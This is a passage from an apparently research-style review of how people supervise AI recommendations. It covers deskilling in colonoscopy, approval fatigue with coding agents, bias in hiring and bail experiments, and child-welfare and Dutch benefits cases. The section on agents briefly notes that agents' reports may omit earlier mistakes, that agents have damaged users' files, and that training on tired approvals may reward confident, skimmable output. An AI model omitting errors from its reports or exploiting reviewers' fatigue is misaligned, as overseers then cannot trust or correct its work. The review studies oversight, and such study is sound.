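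Recruiters draw on their experience of judging hundreds of ordinary applicants when they decide whether someone with an unusual career could do the job. A recruiter who has spent two years confirming automated scores has had less of that practice, and a new recruiter may have had none.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* looked for this kind of loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies. These doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that helps find adenomas. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after its introduction, covering 1,443 procedures and 19 doctors. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, with a 95% confidence interval for the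 decline of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study's design makes it difficult to attribute the decline to AI. After 2021, the centres randomly assigned patients to colonoscopy with or without AI, but the study's main comparison was between earlier and later patients, who were not randomly assigned to the two periods. The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have had more work. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. The researchers told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher, and took this as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But some of those centres may have had an unusually good period before AI was introduced, in which case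 their rates would have tended to fall anyway.

A more recent Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
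|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group. This trial also compared different periods, and some of the inexperienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last one. Its estimates are compatible with a small loss of skill, though a drop as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in these doctors. Lasting damage from a period of AI use is therefore possible but far from established. Neither study followed doctors who had used AI for most of their careers, the most worrying case under Bainbridge's argument.

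### AI agents multiply the decisions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, taking actions such as searching files or sending messages. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make all of these problems worse. Someone reviewing a risk score has one output to check, while someone reviewing an agent may have to follow its plan, the tools it chooses and what it does with them, and the agent often works faster than anyone can read. An early mistake can affect every later step, and the agent's report may leave it out. The reviewer is usually also the user, who is trying to get something else done.

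If an employer replaced the scoring system in the hiring example with an agent that searched for references, compared documents and wrote to applicants, each file might involve ten actions. A recruiter who had to approve every action for 50 files a day would have 500 approvals to make and just under a minute for each.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone is not enough to conclude that users are careless. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 software developers, suggests that many approve actions without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents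 or risky practices did this more often than others, so awareness of the danger was evidently not enough to make them careful. Many respondents also found supervising agents mentally demanding, even though agents had reduced their overall workload.

Some requests are also hard to judge however much attention the user pays. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, it might show a short, routine-looking command that runs a script, but not what the script would do to the user's files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, not growing trust.

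Tired reviewers could also affect future systems. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may produce more output like that, which would make careful review even harder. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have observed it.

Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise, often in the middle of a longer plan. That is a good reason to expect the work to be harder, but not to expect reviewers to lose their abilities. Their evidence for this loss comes mostly from self-reports and studies of other kinds of AI use, and the Norwegian colonoscopy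 results suggest that it is at least not inevitable.

### The case for fewer checks

Organisations may be asking people to check too much. Claude Code users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans the assistant shows them. A plan may be easier to judge than a command, and users see it before the agent has done much. Some rejections will only reflect a preference for another approach, so 39% is not the share of bad plans that users catch. Still, the same people who approve commands almost automatically are willing to object to plans.

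Experienced users seem to move towards this kind of supervision on their own initiative, giving permission less often but stepping in more often when they see something they dislike. According to The Decoder's account of an Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that this share rises to over 40% with experience, while interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns.

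Software can take over some of the remaining checks. In the experiment, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the planted commands, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers caught only six that the software let through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted agents whose actions are limited, visible and reversible, which suggests reserving human approval for actions that are hard to undo.

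The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal for medicine. A scholar named Price suggests testing medical AI with minimal supervision by clinicians before it reaches the market. Experts would then spot-check it or audit random samples of its work. This would show regulators how well the system performs without a doctor to correct it, and would not depend on busy doctors catching each error.

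These ideas transfer only partly to hiring. Software can block a command that deletes a database because the command is recognisably dangerous. But wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant looks much like any other rejection, and the employer may have no automatic way to tell the two apart. A recruiter who reviewed 10 files a day instead of 50 could spend 48 minutes on each, but 40 applicants a day would get no human review. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the employer chooses the 10.

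## What reviewers decide when a recommendation is biased

A reviewer who knows that a system is biased still has to decide each case, and may follow the recommendation anyway or replace the system's bias with their own. The results of experiments on this seem to differ sharply. In one, people sided with a biased system about 90% of the time, and in another they barely followed it.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

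The experiment in which reviewers seldom followed the recommendations comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house research service. To get applicants whose performance they could measure, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, first had 528 people in Germany and Italy add up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. These people also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back.

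Then 1,411 professionals each chose between 12 pairs of these applicants. Those in human resources (HR) chose whom to hire to do the sums, and those in banking chose whom to lend to. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Their pay depended on how many sums the person they hired got right, or on how much the borrower repaid.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used all six characteristics and strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. The researchers told both AI groups how their AI worked, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The generic AI's grades also appeared next to each characteristic, so a reviewer could see a woman lose marks for being a woman.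 The experiment therefore tests whether people correct a bias they know about, not whether they can discover one.

Most reviewers gave the AI little weight. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the JRC's summary, says that people were just as likely to follow either system. This is true but could suggest that they followed both closely.

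HR professionals with the generic AI hired people who got about 60 sums right, while the AI's choices got about 65. Under the payment rules, following the AI would have earned them about €0.84 more, on top of average earnings of €6.00. Reviewers without any AI did no better than chance. Disregarding the AI looks like algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. However, the researchers did not test their models on a separate set of applicants, so these figures may overstate how good the advice was.

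The advice still affected whom reviewers chose. Without AI, reviewers slightly favoured women. A woman paired with an otherwise similar man had about a 54% chance of being chosen. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. Choices also moved towards men with the generic AI, but Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result in two ways. Their 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that discrimination against men turned into discrimination against women. In the full report's detailed results, they describe a reduction in discrimination against men, with a reversal among male reviewers. Because the original preference was only a few percentage points, a small influence was enough to produce either result.

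The effect on nationality is clearer. The generic AI made reviewers less likely to choose Italian applicants. This shift was larger among Italian reviewers, who were not biased against Italians without it. German reviewers were biased against Italians even without the generic AI, and the fair AI did not change that.

### Overriding a fair system

The German reviewers' behaviour is an example of selective overriding, in which reviewers depart from a system more readily when its recommendation conflicts with their own preferences. Before the task, the researchers asked everyone which characteristics mattered to them and what kind of applicant they favoured. Most Germans preferred German applicants and most Italians preferred Italians. The more strongly someone preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose them, and this link was about equally strong whether they had the fair AI, the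 generic AI or no AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers overrode the fair AI in favour of the people they already preferred. They found no sign that the fair AI made matters worse, which they had worried about because a prejudiced reviewer could take its neutral grades as a starting point and adjust them more precisely. The fair AI removed one source of bias from the decision, but the reviewers' preferences had as much influence as before.

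Warning people about the generic AI may have had little effect because many of them did not object to what it did. When the researchers asked whether it was acceptable to choose someone by gender in this task, the average answer fell between "no, rarely" and "yes, sometimes". Reviewers also rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them that one could lead them to discriminate. People's reports of how much they had relied on the AI were unrelated to how much they had followed it, so an employer could not learn much by asking them.

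In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described how they made such decisions at work. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI. The interviewees were volunteers, so their views may not be typical, but they suggest that an employer who wants recruiters to correct a bias has to tell them that doing so is part of the job.

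### Choosing between equally good candidates

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed recommendations much more closely. They recruited people in the United States through an online platform and had them screen résumés for 16 occupations, half high-status and half low-status. After exclusions, the analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 screening scenarios. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview.

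Four of the five candidates were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. All were men, and their names and memberships in student and cultural groups indicated their race. The fifth candidate was an unqualified decoy who helped hide the purpose of the experiment. The researchers told participants only that they wanted to know whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time.

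Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no AI or when the AI recommended one candidate from each group. When a strongly biased AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other, they mostly followed its recommendations. For high-status jobs, they chose both recommended candidates about 90% of the time, whether the AI favoured the white candidates or the others. For low-status jobs, they did so about 85% of the time.

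The 90% is the share of decisions in which the favoured group got two of the three places, not that group's share of the people chosen. Reviewers who avoided the decoy had to choose at least one person from each group. On average, about 95% of the favoured candidates and 55% of the others got an interview, a selection gap of about 40 percentage points, where the largest gap the task allowed was 50.

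People also followed milder biases. In some scenarios, the AI favoured white candidates about as strongly as three real language models had when the researchers used them to rank résumés. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

Doubting the AI's recommendations gave participants only limited protection from its bias. Even those who called the recommendations poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI strongly favoured the other group. Inattention doesn't seem to explain the results, because before the analysis Wilson and colleagues removed the 15% of scenarios in which participants picked the unqualified decoy.

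Half the participants took an implicit association test before screening the résumés, and half took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when, for example, white faces share a response key with high-status words. Some employers use similar tests in bias training. Participants who took the test first were about 13 percentage points more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. For Asian candidates, the main difference was in low-status jobs, where these participants favoured them about 13 points less. Both differences went against common stereotypes.

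This result is tentative. Task order had a significant effect that depended on the job's status, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13-point figures was significant. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant change in how strongly participants responded to the AI. The test may have made people think about race in general without making them rely less on the recommendations. Participants' scores on the test did not help predict their choices.

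### Some systems pass on more bias than others

*Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment in which the candidates did differ in suitability. Online participants read eight short biographies and tried to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation. The other four worked in an easily confused one, so someone looking for surgeons also saw four physicians. Each occupation had equal numbers of men and women.

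Some participants worked alone, and others got recommendations from either a bag-of-words model, which uses the words in a text but not their order, or a neural network, which is more complex. The screen looked the same for both models and showed only who the AI recommended.

The researchers measured bias as the share of women in the occupation whom people or systems correctly picked, minus the same share for men. The table gives this difference in percentage points for two of the six tasks. A negative number means a bias towards men, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

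| Task and system | People alone | System alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons, bag-of-words | −6 | −16* | −16* |
| Surgeons, neural network | −6 | −7* | −3 |
| Paralegals, bag-of-words | +9* | +23* | +15* |
| Paralegals, neural network | +9* | +11* | +3 |

Both systems made participants more accurate, but only the bag-of-words model seemed to pass on its bias. Participants also accepted more of its mistakes. In the surgeon task, they made the same wrong choice as the model 81% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 65% for the neural network and 56% for random recommendations. The last figure is high because surgeons are hard to tell from physicians, so participants would often have made the same mistake on their own.

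Peng and colleagues suggest that people find a simple model easier to understand and therefore trust it more. They did not test this, and someone who saw one set of eight biographies had little opportunity to learn how the model worked. Its mistakes may instead have looked more plausible, for instance if it mistook a physician for a surgeon because the biography mentioned operations. Some of the bias may also have come from the participants or from chance, since people who got random recommendations for surgeons favoured men by 13 points.

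An employer cannot tell how biased the final decisions will be from the system's bias alone. The neural network favoured women among paralegals by 11 points, about as much as people did without help, yet people who used it showed no significant bias.

### A score that counts more against some people

A reviewer can also introduce bias by giving the same system more weight for one group than for another. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked online participants to estimate the chance that real defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again before it. Each of the 1,156 participants in this part of the experiment judged 40 defendants and earned more for accurate estimates. Most also saw a computer-generated risk score. The system behind the score did not use race, but participants saw each defendant's race in a short profile.

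Green and Chen calculated the score's influence as they would the weight of advice, but used the average estimate of people who had not seen the score as the initial estimate. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Suppose people without the score would estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, and the score is 50%. With this much influence, the score would raise the estimate to 40% for a Black defendant but only to about 32% for a white one.

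Scores lower than participants' own estimates tended to reduce those estimates more for white defendants, although this difference was smaller and mostly not significant. The gap in influence for higher scores shrank from 0.38 to 0.07 when participants had to make their own estimate before seeing the score.

Race may not account for all of this, because the defendants were real people who also differed in other ways. Of the Black defendants, 67% had previous arrests, compared with 38% of the white defendants. Participants may have found a high score more believable for someone with a long record. Green and Chen's participants were members of the public, and judges may behave differently.

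Participants might have had a good reason to vary the score's influence if they had relied on it more when it was accurate, but they generally did not. Green and Chen tested ten versions of the task, five about defendants and five about loans. In only one version did people rely on the score more when it was more accurate. In three they relied on it less, and in the other six there was no clear relationship.

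### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

These experiments leave open whether people respond to a recommendation differently because it comes from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (2026). Each teacher saw a student's exercise, a list showing which of its five parts were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly attributed the grade to a colleague or to an AI.

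The suggested grade of 5 was always wrong. For some teachers, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the main outcome was how far it was from the fair grade in either direction. A teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

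When the suggested grade was too harsh, teachers were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague. If they thought it came from an AI, they were about 0.3 points further away after statistical adjustments, an increase of 22%. When the suggested grade was too lenient, they were about 1.9 points from the fair grade, and it made no significant difference whether they thought the suggestion came from a colleague or an AI.

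The more worrying result may be that much of the error remained under either label. The list made the fair grade easy to work out, yet the average teacher's grade was still off by about half as much as the suggested grade, or more. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for not giving the fair grade, such as reluctance to give any student a 2. The researchers also offered no reward for accuracy, only a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey.

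Goulas and colleagues think teachers let the AI's harsh grades stand mainly because they saw the AI as competent. The evidence for this is weak. The researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had graded, and on average teachers rated the AI as less competent than a human colleague.

The experiment didn't involve bias between groups, but its result could matter for bias. A biased system often does harm through harsh errors, such as rejecting qualified people from group B in the hiring example. If recruiters are slower to correct harsh scores from software than from a colleague, more of those rejections will stand. This extends a result about grading to hiring, which the experiment didn't test.

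### Why people followed one system and disregarded another

The figures of 90% and 55% come from different tasks, but they are more comparable than they look. The 90% figure, from Wilson and colleagues' experiment, is based on every pair of one recommended and one unrecommended candidate in which only one got an interview. With the strongly biased AI and a high-status job, the recommended candidate got the interview in about 90% of these pairs. In the JRC experiment, reviewers chose the candidate with the much better grade about 55% of the time.

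| | Wilson and colleagues | Gaudeul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Online participants | HR and banking professionals |
| Candidates | Equally qualified, apart from a decoy | Different in education, income, interview score and other ways |
| Task | Read a job description and five résumés in four minutes | Compare six characteristics of two applicants, 12 times |
| Warning about bias | None | Before the task |
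| Reviewers' own criteria | Not requested beforehand | Stated beforehand and shown back to them in a table |
| Pay | Fixed | Higher if the chosen applicant performed better |

Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so any explanation of the difference is an inference from comparing the experiments.

The most likely explanation is that Wilson and colleagues' participants could follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate. They had four equally good candidates for three places, so any reason to prefer one candidate could settle the choice. Using the AI as a tie-breaker is reasonable for one person making one decision, but it produces a large selection gap when the AI breaks every tie in favour of the same group. The JRC's reviewers could see differences they considered important, such as a better interview score, so following the AI sometimes meant acting against their own view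 of who was better.

The time limit probably strengthened the effect. Four minutes is a short time to review five résumés, and a recommendation is the quickest thing on the screen to read. The JRC's reviewers needed less help because they had only six short entries to compare for each applicant. They had also just stated their own criteria and seen them in a table, which may have encouraged them to stick to those criteria. Experience may also have contributed, since professionals may be more confident in their own judgment, although the Greek teachers were professionals too and left much of the suggested error uncorrected.

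Two other differences between the studies explain less than one might expect. The warning about discrimination could explain why people disregarded the generic AI, but they disregarded the fair AI just as much. Pay should have made the JRC's reviewers more likely to follow the AI, because they had a financial reason to do so and Wilson and colleagues' participants did not. But a bonus for good decisions gives people a reason to follow an AI only if they believe it decides better than they do, and the JRC's reviewers got no feedback that could have shown them whether it did. The business students who resisted most of the bias in Luong and colleagues' loan experiment got such feedback.

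If this account is right, reviewers will follow a biased system most closely when candidates are hard to tell apart and time is short. Employers often use screening software in those conditions. A recruiter with 50 files a day may recognise an outstanding applicant from group B whom the system has rejected, but will have more trouble judging the many applicants who are similarly qualified.

### How both responses can leave a bias

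Simple arithmetic shows why neither following nor disregarding a system guarantees a fair outcome. Suppose a recruiter follows the system in a share w of cases and decides independently in the rest, and that the applicant's group has no effect on which cases these are. Then

final selection gap = w × system's gap + (1 − w) × recruiter's own gap

In the hiring example, the system favours group A by 10 points. An unbiased recruiter who follows it in 90% of cases leaves a gap of 9 points, and one who follows it in half of cases leaves a gap of 5. If a different system has no gap but the recruiter's own decisions favour A by 8 points, following that system half the time leaves a gap of 4 points.

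Opposite biases can partly cancel out. If the recruiter's own decisions favoured B by 8 points, following the original system half the time would leave a gap of only 1 point. This may have happened with gender in the JRC experiment, where reviewers tended to favour women and the generic AI tended to favour men. But a small gap can hide many unfair decisions, some caused by the system's bias and others by the recruiter's.

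Human changes can also improve on a biased system. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) analysed recruiting data and found that human review made the AI's shortlists more gender-balanced. Which cases recruiters change therefore matters as much as how many they change.

A recruiter can create a gap between groups by overriding only a few of a fair system's recommendations. Suppose the system assesses 500 people from each of two groups, A and B, and recommends 250 from each, of whom 225 are qualified. The recruiter accepts every rejection but overrides 10 recommendations from A and 40 from B, choosing them without regard to ability. That leaves 240 people from A and 210 from B, a selection gap of 6 points, and about 36 of the 40 people removed from B would have been qualified. The recruiter has still agreed with the system in 95% of cases. An employer who looked only at that figure might worry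 that the recruiter was accepting recommendations without checking them, when in fact the recruiter had created the entire gap.

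## Human review in courts, child welfare, benefits and recruitment

Researchers have also studied judges, child welfare staff and recruiters who review automated recommendations in their ordinary work. These studies avoid the artificial tasks of the laboratory experiments, but researchers seldom know what the right decision was. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime if released.

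### Kentucky judges and a new recommendation

In much of the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant must pay money, called bail, to leave jail before trial. Kentucky has used risk assessments for this decision since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In 2011, the state's tool was a checklist that gave points for factors such as a pending case or an earlier failure to appear in court. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The judge then decided within a few minutes.

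In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from defendants at low or moderate risk. The checklist still produced risk levels in the same way, so *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) could separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. The study covers about 131,000 cases and compares low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk ones, for whom the law recommended nothing. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%.

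That is a large change, but judges still often departed from the recommendation. It covered 90% of cases, and even after the increase, judges required money in roughly half of those. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, which had been optional, so part of the increase could have come from judges having new information. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, the recommendation itself made judges 30–40% more likely to waive money bail for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off, an increase of about 5 or 6 percentage points from 16%.

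Albright argues that the recommendation reduced the judges' liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. The results fit this explanation, but also fit judges simply deferring to the legislature.

The effect on the number of people in jail was much smaller. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that similar reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools. Megan Stevenson's 2018 paper *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, which first examined the Kentucky law, found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. This is consistent with Albright's result because some defendants pay their bail and go home, so waiving it for them changes the judge's decision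 but not the number of people in jail.

### How fair-minded judges can produce a racial gap

The recommendation helped white defendants more than Black defendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) estimated that it raised the rate at which judges waived money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, the two rates were similar, at about 31% and 30%.

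If every judge had followed the recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had high risk scores. The actual difference was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the recommendation's effect came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. When Albright accounted for differences in how individual judges responded, the racial difference in the effect shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

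Suppose, for example, that one judge sees 95 white and 5 Black defendants, and another sees 60 white and 40 Black defendants. After the law, the first judge's rate of waiving money bail rises by 20 percentage points for both groups, and the second judge's rises by 5 points for both. Neither judge treats the groups differently, yet across both courts the rate rises by about 14 points for white defendants and about 7 for Black defendants. Checking each judge's decisions separately for racial bias would not reveal this gap.

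The reason the judges responded differently is less clear. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to give them less political protection. But the link between a judge's response and the share of Black defendants was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for whether the county was rural. The study also has less than three months of data from before the law, which makes it harder to rule out other trends.

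### Two randomised trials of the same score

Two trials tested a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. It uses age and eight or nine facts about criminal history and current charges, but not race or gender. Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn the scores into a recommendation.

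The first trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. A court employee numbered cases as they arrived, and this numbering made it essentially random whether the judge received the PSA (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). Judges had other information about each case and could ignore the recommendation. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

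*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from the second trial, which took place in four Utah counties. The table compares judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendation, which the researchers knew even when the judge did not. "Harsher" means the judge required money for release when the PSA recommended release without it.

| Judge's decision | Wisconsin, without PSA | Wisconsin, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
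|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |
| Harsher | 9% | 7% | 53% | 46% |
| More lenient | 21% | 17% | 5% | 6% |

Judges in both places agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often when they could see it. In Wisconsin, they agreed with the PSA in 76% of cases, but they would have agreed in 70% without seeing it. Without a comparison group, the 76% figure could make the PSA seem much more influential than it was.

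### Did the score improve the judges' decisions?

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: releasing without bail someone who then offends, and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but with random assignment they can compare how often it happened with and without the PSA.

Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, and judges release 750 of them without bail. Of those released, 600 in the first half and 620 in the second do not go on to offend. Because defendants are randomly assigned, both halves contain, apart from chance, the same number of people who would not offend if released. The second group of judges must therefore have required bail from 20 fewer people who did not need it. They also released 20 fewer people who went on to offend, so they made 40 fewer errors. This calculation gives the difference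 in errors but not the total for either half.

In Wisconsin, this difference was close to zero, so the PSA did not make judges more accurate. Always following the PSA would probably have been worse, mainly because it would have required bail from more people who would not have offended. When judges could see the recommendation, they overrode it in about a quarter of cases, and these overrides seem to have helped on balance.

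The analysis used interim data, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present it as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final result. The average may also depend on who the judges were. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reassigned some of the Wisconsin cases to simulated judges to see how the judges' responses to the PSA would change the estimated effect.

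Utah's judges had less information and held no hearing. They decided from a file with the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they looked up themselves and, in half the trial's cases, the PSA. When the PSA recommended release without money bail, judges agreed in 20% of cases if they had not seen the recommendation and 28% if they had. They still rejected almost three-quarters of the release recommendations they saw.

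Whether the PSA improved decisions in Utah depends on how much harm one thinks bail does. Imai and colleagues calculated the results under many assumptions. The more harmful they assumed bail to be, the better the decisions with the PSA looked, because judges who saw it were more lenient. Under other assumptions, the data did not clearly favour either group. The analysis also assumes that the researchers saw everything relevant that the judges saw. This is more plausible than usual because the judges decided from files, which the researchers obtained.

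Imai and colleagues also point out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, not whether bail would make a difference. Two defendants may both have a 30% risk of offending, but bail might stop one from offending and have no effect on the other. It might even make a third defendant more likely to offend, for example if they lose their job as a result. A judge who overrides the score to treat these defendants differently may therefore be right even if the score is perfectly accurate.

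### Which judges should override

An average across judges can hide large differences in skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined these differences in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using bail decisions from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. They compared the misconduct rate among defendants each judge released with the rate expected if an algorithm had released the same share of defendants.

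About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked more than the others did. They also reacted less to dramatic but irrelevant events. Albright cites a finding from the same research that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime.

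The comparison requires assumptions about how defendants would have behaved if judges had released them, and the evidence on why some judges did better is only suggestive. Even so, the result makes it hard to defend either a general rule that reviewers should follow the system or one that they should trust their own judgment.

The finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang also seems to conflict with the Wisconsin trial, where judges did better than the PSA. One reason may be that the two studies made different comparisons. The Wisconsin judges required bail from fewer people than the PSA recommended, so they may have done better because they were more lenient, not because they were better at predicting who would offend. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang removed this advantage by holding the release rate constant.

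### Child welfare workers in Pennsylvania

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which cases to investigate. Since 2016, a tool has used county records to score each case from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so workers saw wrong scores without knowing it.

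In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores affected by this accident and compared them with the scores workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's allegations, which the score did not include, and could look up the family's history themselves.

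This is some of the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors in their everyday work. But the corrected score was only a better prediction and did not prove what a child needed. The fault also produced errors in individual cases, which are easier to notice than bias against a group.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared workers' decisions over four years with those that an algorithm's score alone would have produced. Relying on the score alone would have led to investigations of Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than for white children. The workers' decisions reduced that gap to 9 points. In interviews, workers said they considered the family's whole situation and made allowances for the tool's limits.

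The score-only decisions are hypothetical, since the county never let the tool decide alone. The study also cannot show how large the gap should have been, because some of it may reflect real differences in the danger to children. A smaller gap would be a bad result if workers achieved it by leaving children in danger.

In a field experiment, Grimon and Mills randomly determined whether child protection workers could see an algorithm's score when deciding which reports to investigate. In the 2022 version of their paper, access to the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by about a third and narrowed racial differences in contact with the agency.

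Workers with the score investigated more of the children it rated low-risk, and fewer of those it rated high-risk, than workers without it. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score let them focus more on other details of the report. If so, the tool helped even though workers didn't follow it more closely, and an employer who measured only how often they agreed with it would have missed the benefit. The experiment covered one agency, whose workers discussed cases in teams, so the result may not apply to someone reviewing files alone.

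### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax administration used a model to score applications for childcare benefits by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Not having Dutch nationality could increase the score.

The officials could read a flagged family's file and ask for more documents, but they could not tell whether the model had flagged the family because of a suspicious payment or the applicant's nationality. An official who found nothing wrong could not conclude that the flag was a mistake, because they might have missed a problem. The review therefore gave officials no opportunity to notice that nationality was affecting who was investigated.

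The Dutch tax administration demanded that many parents repay all the benefits they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

The model caused only part of this harm. Officials also investigated families through other channels, including whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the harsh repayment rules would have ruined people however the administration had selected them. There is also no comparison group to show how many families officials would have cleared if they had known more. But officials did not know why families had been flagged, so they could hardly have corrected a bias in the flags.

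### Recruiters at Jobindex

The Danish job portal Jobindex gives its recruiters much more freedom. For each vacancy, its AI suggests 100 candidates from a database of over 180,000 CVs. Recruiters can choose from this list, search the database themselves, or do both. They usually contact 15 to 25 candidates.

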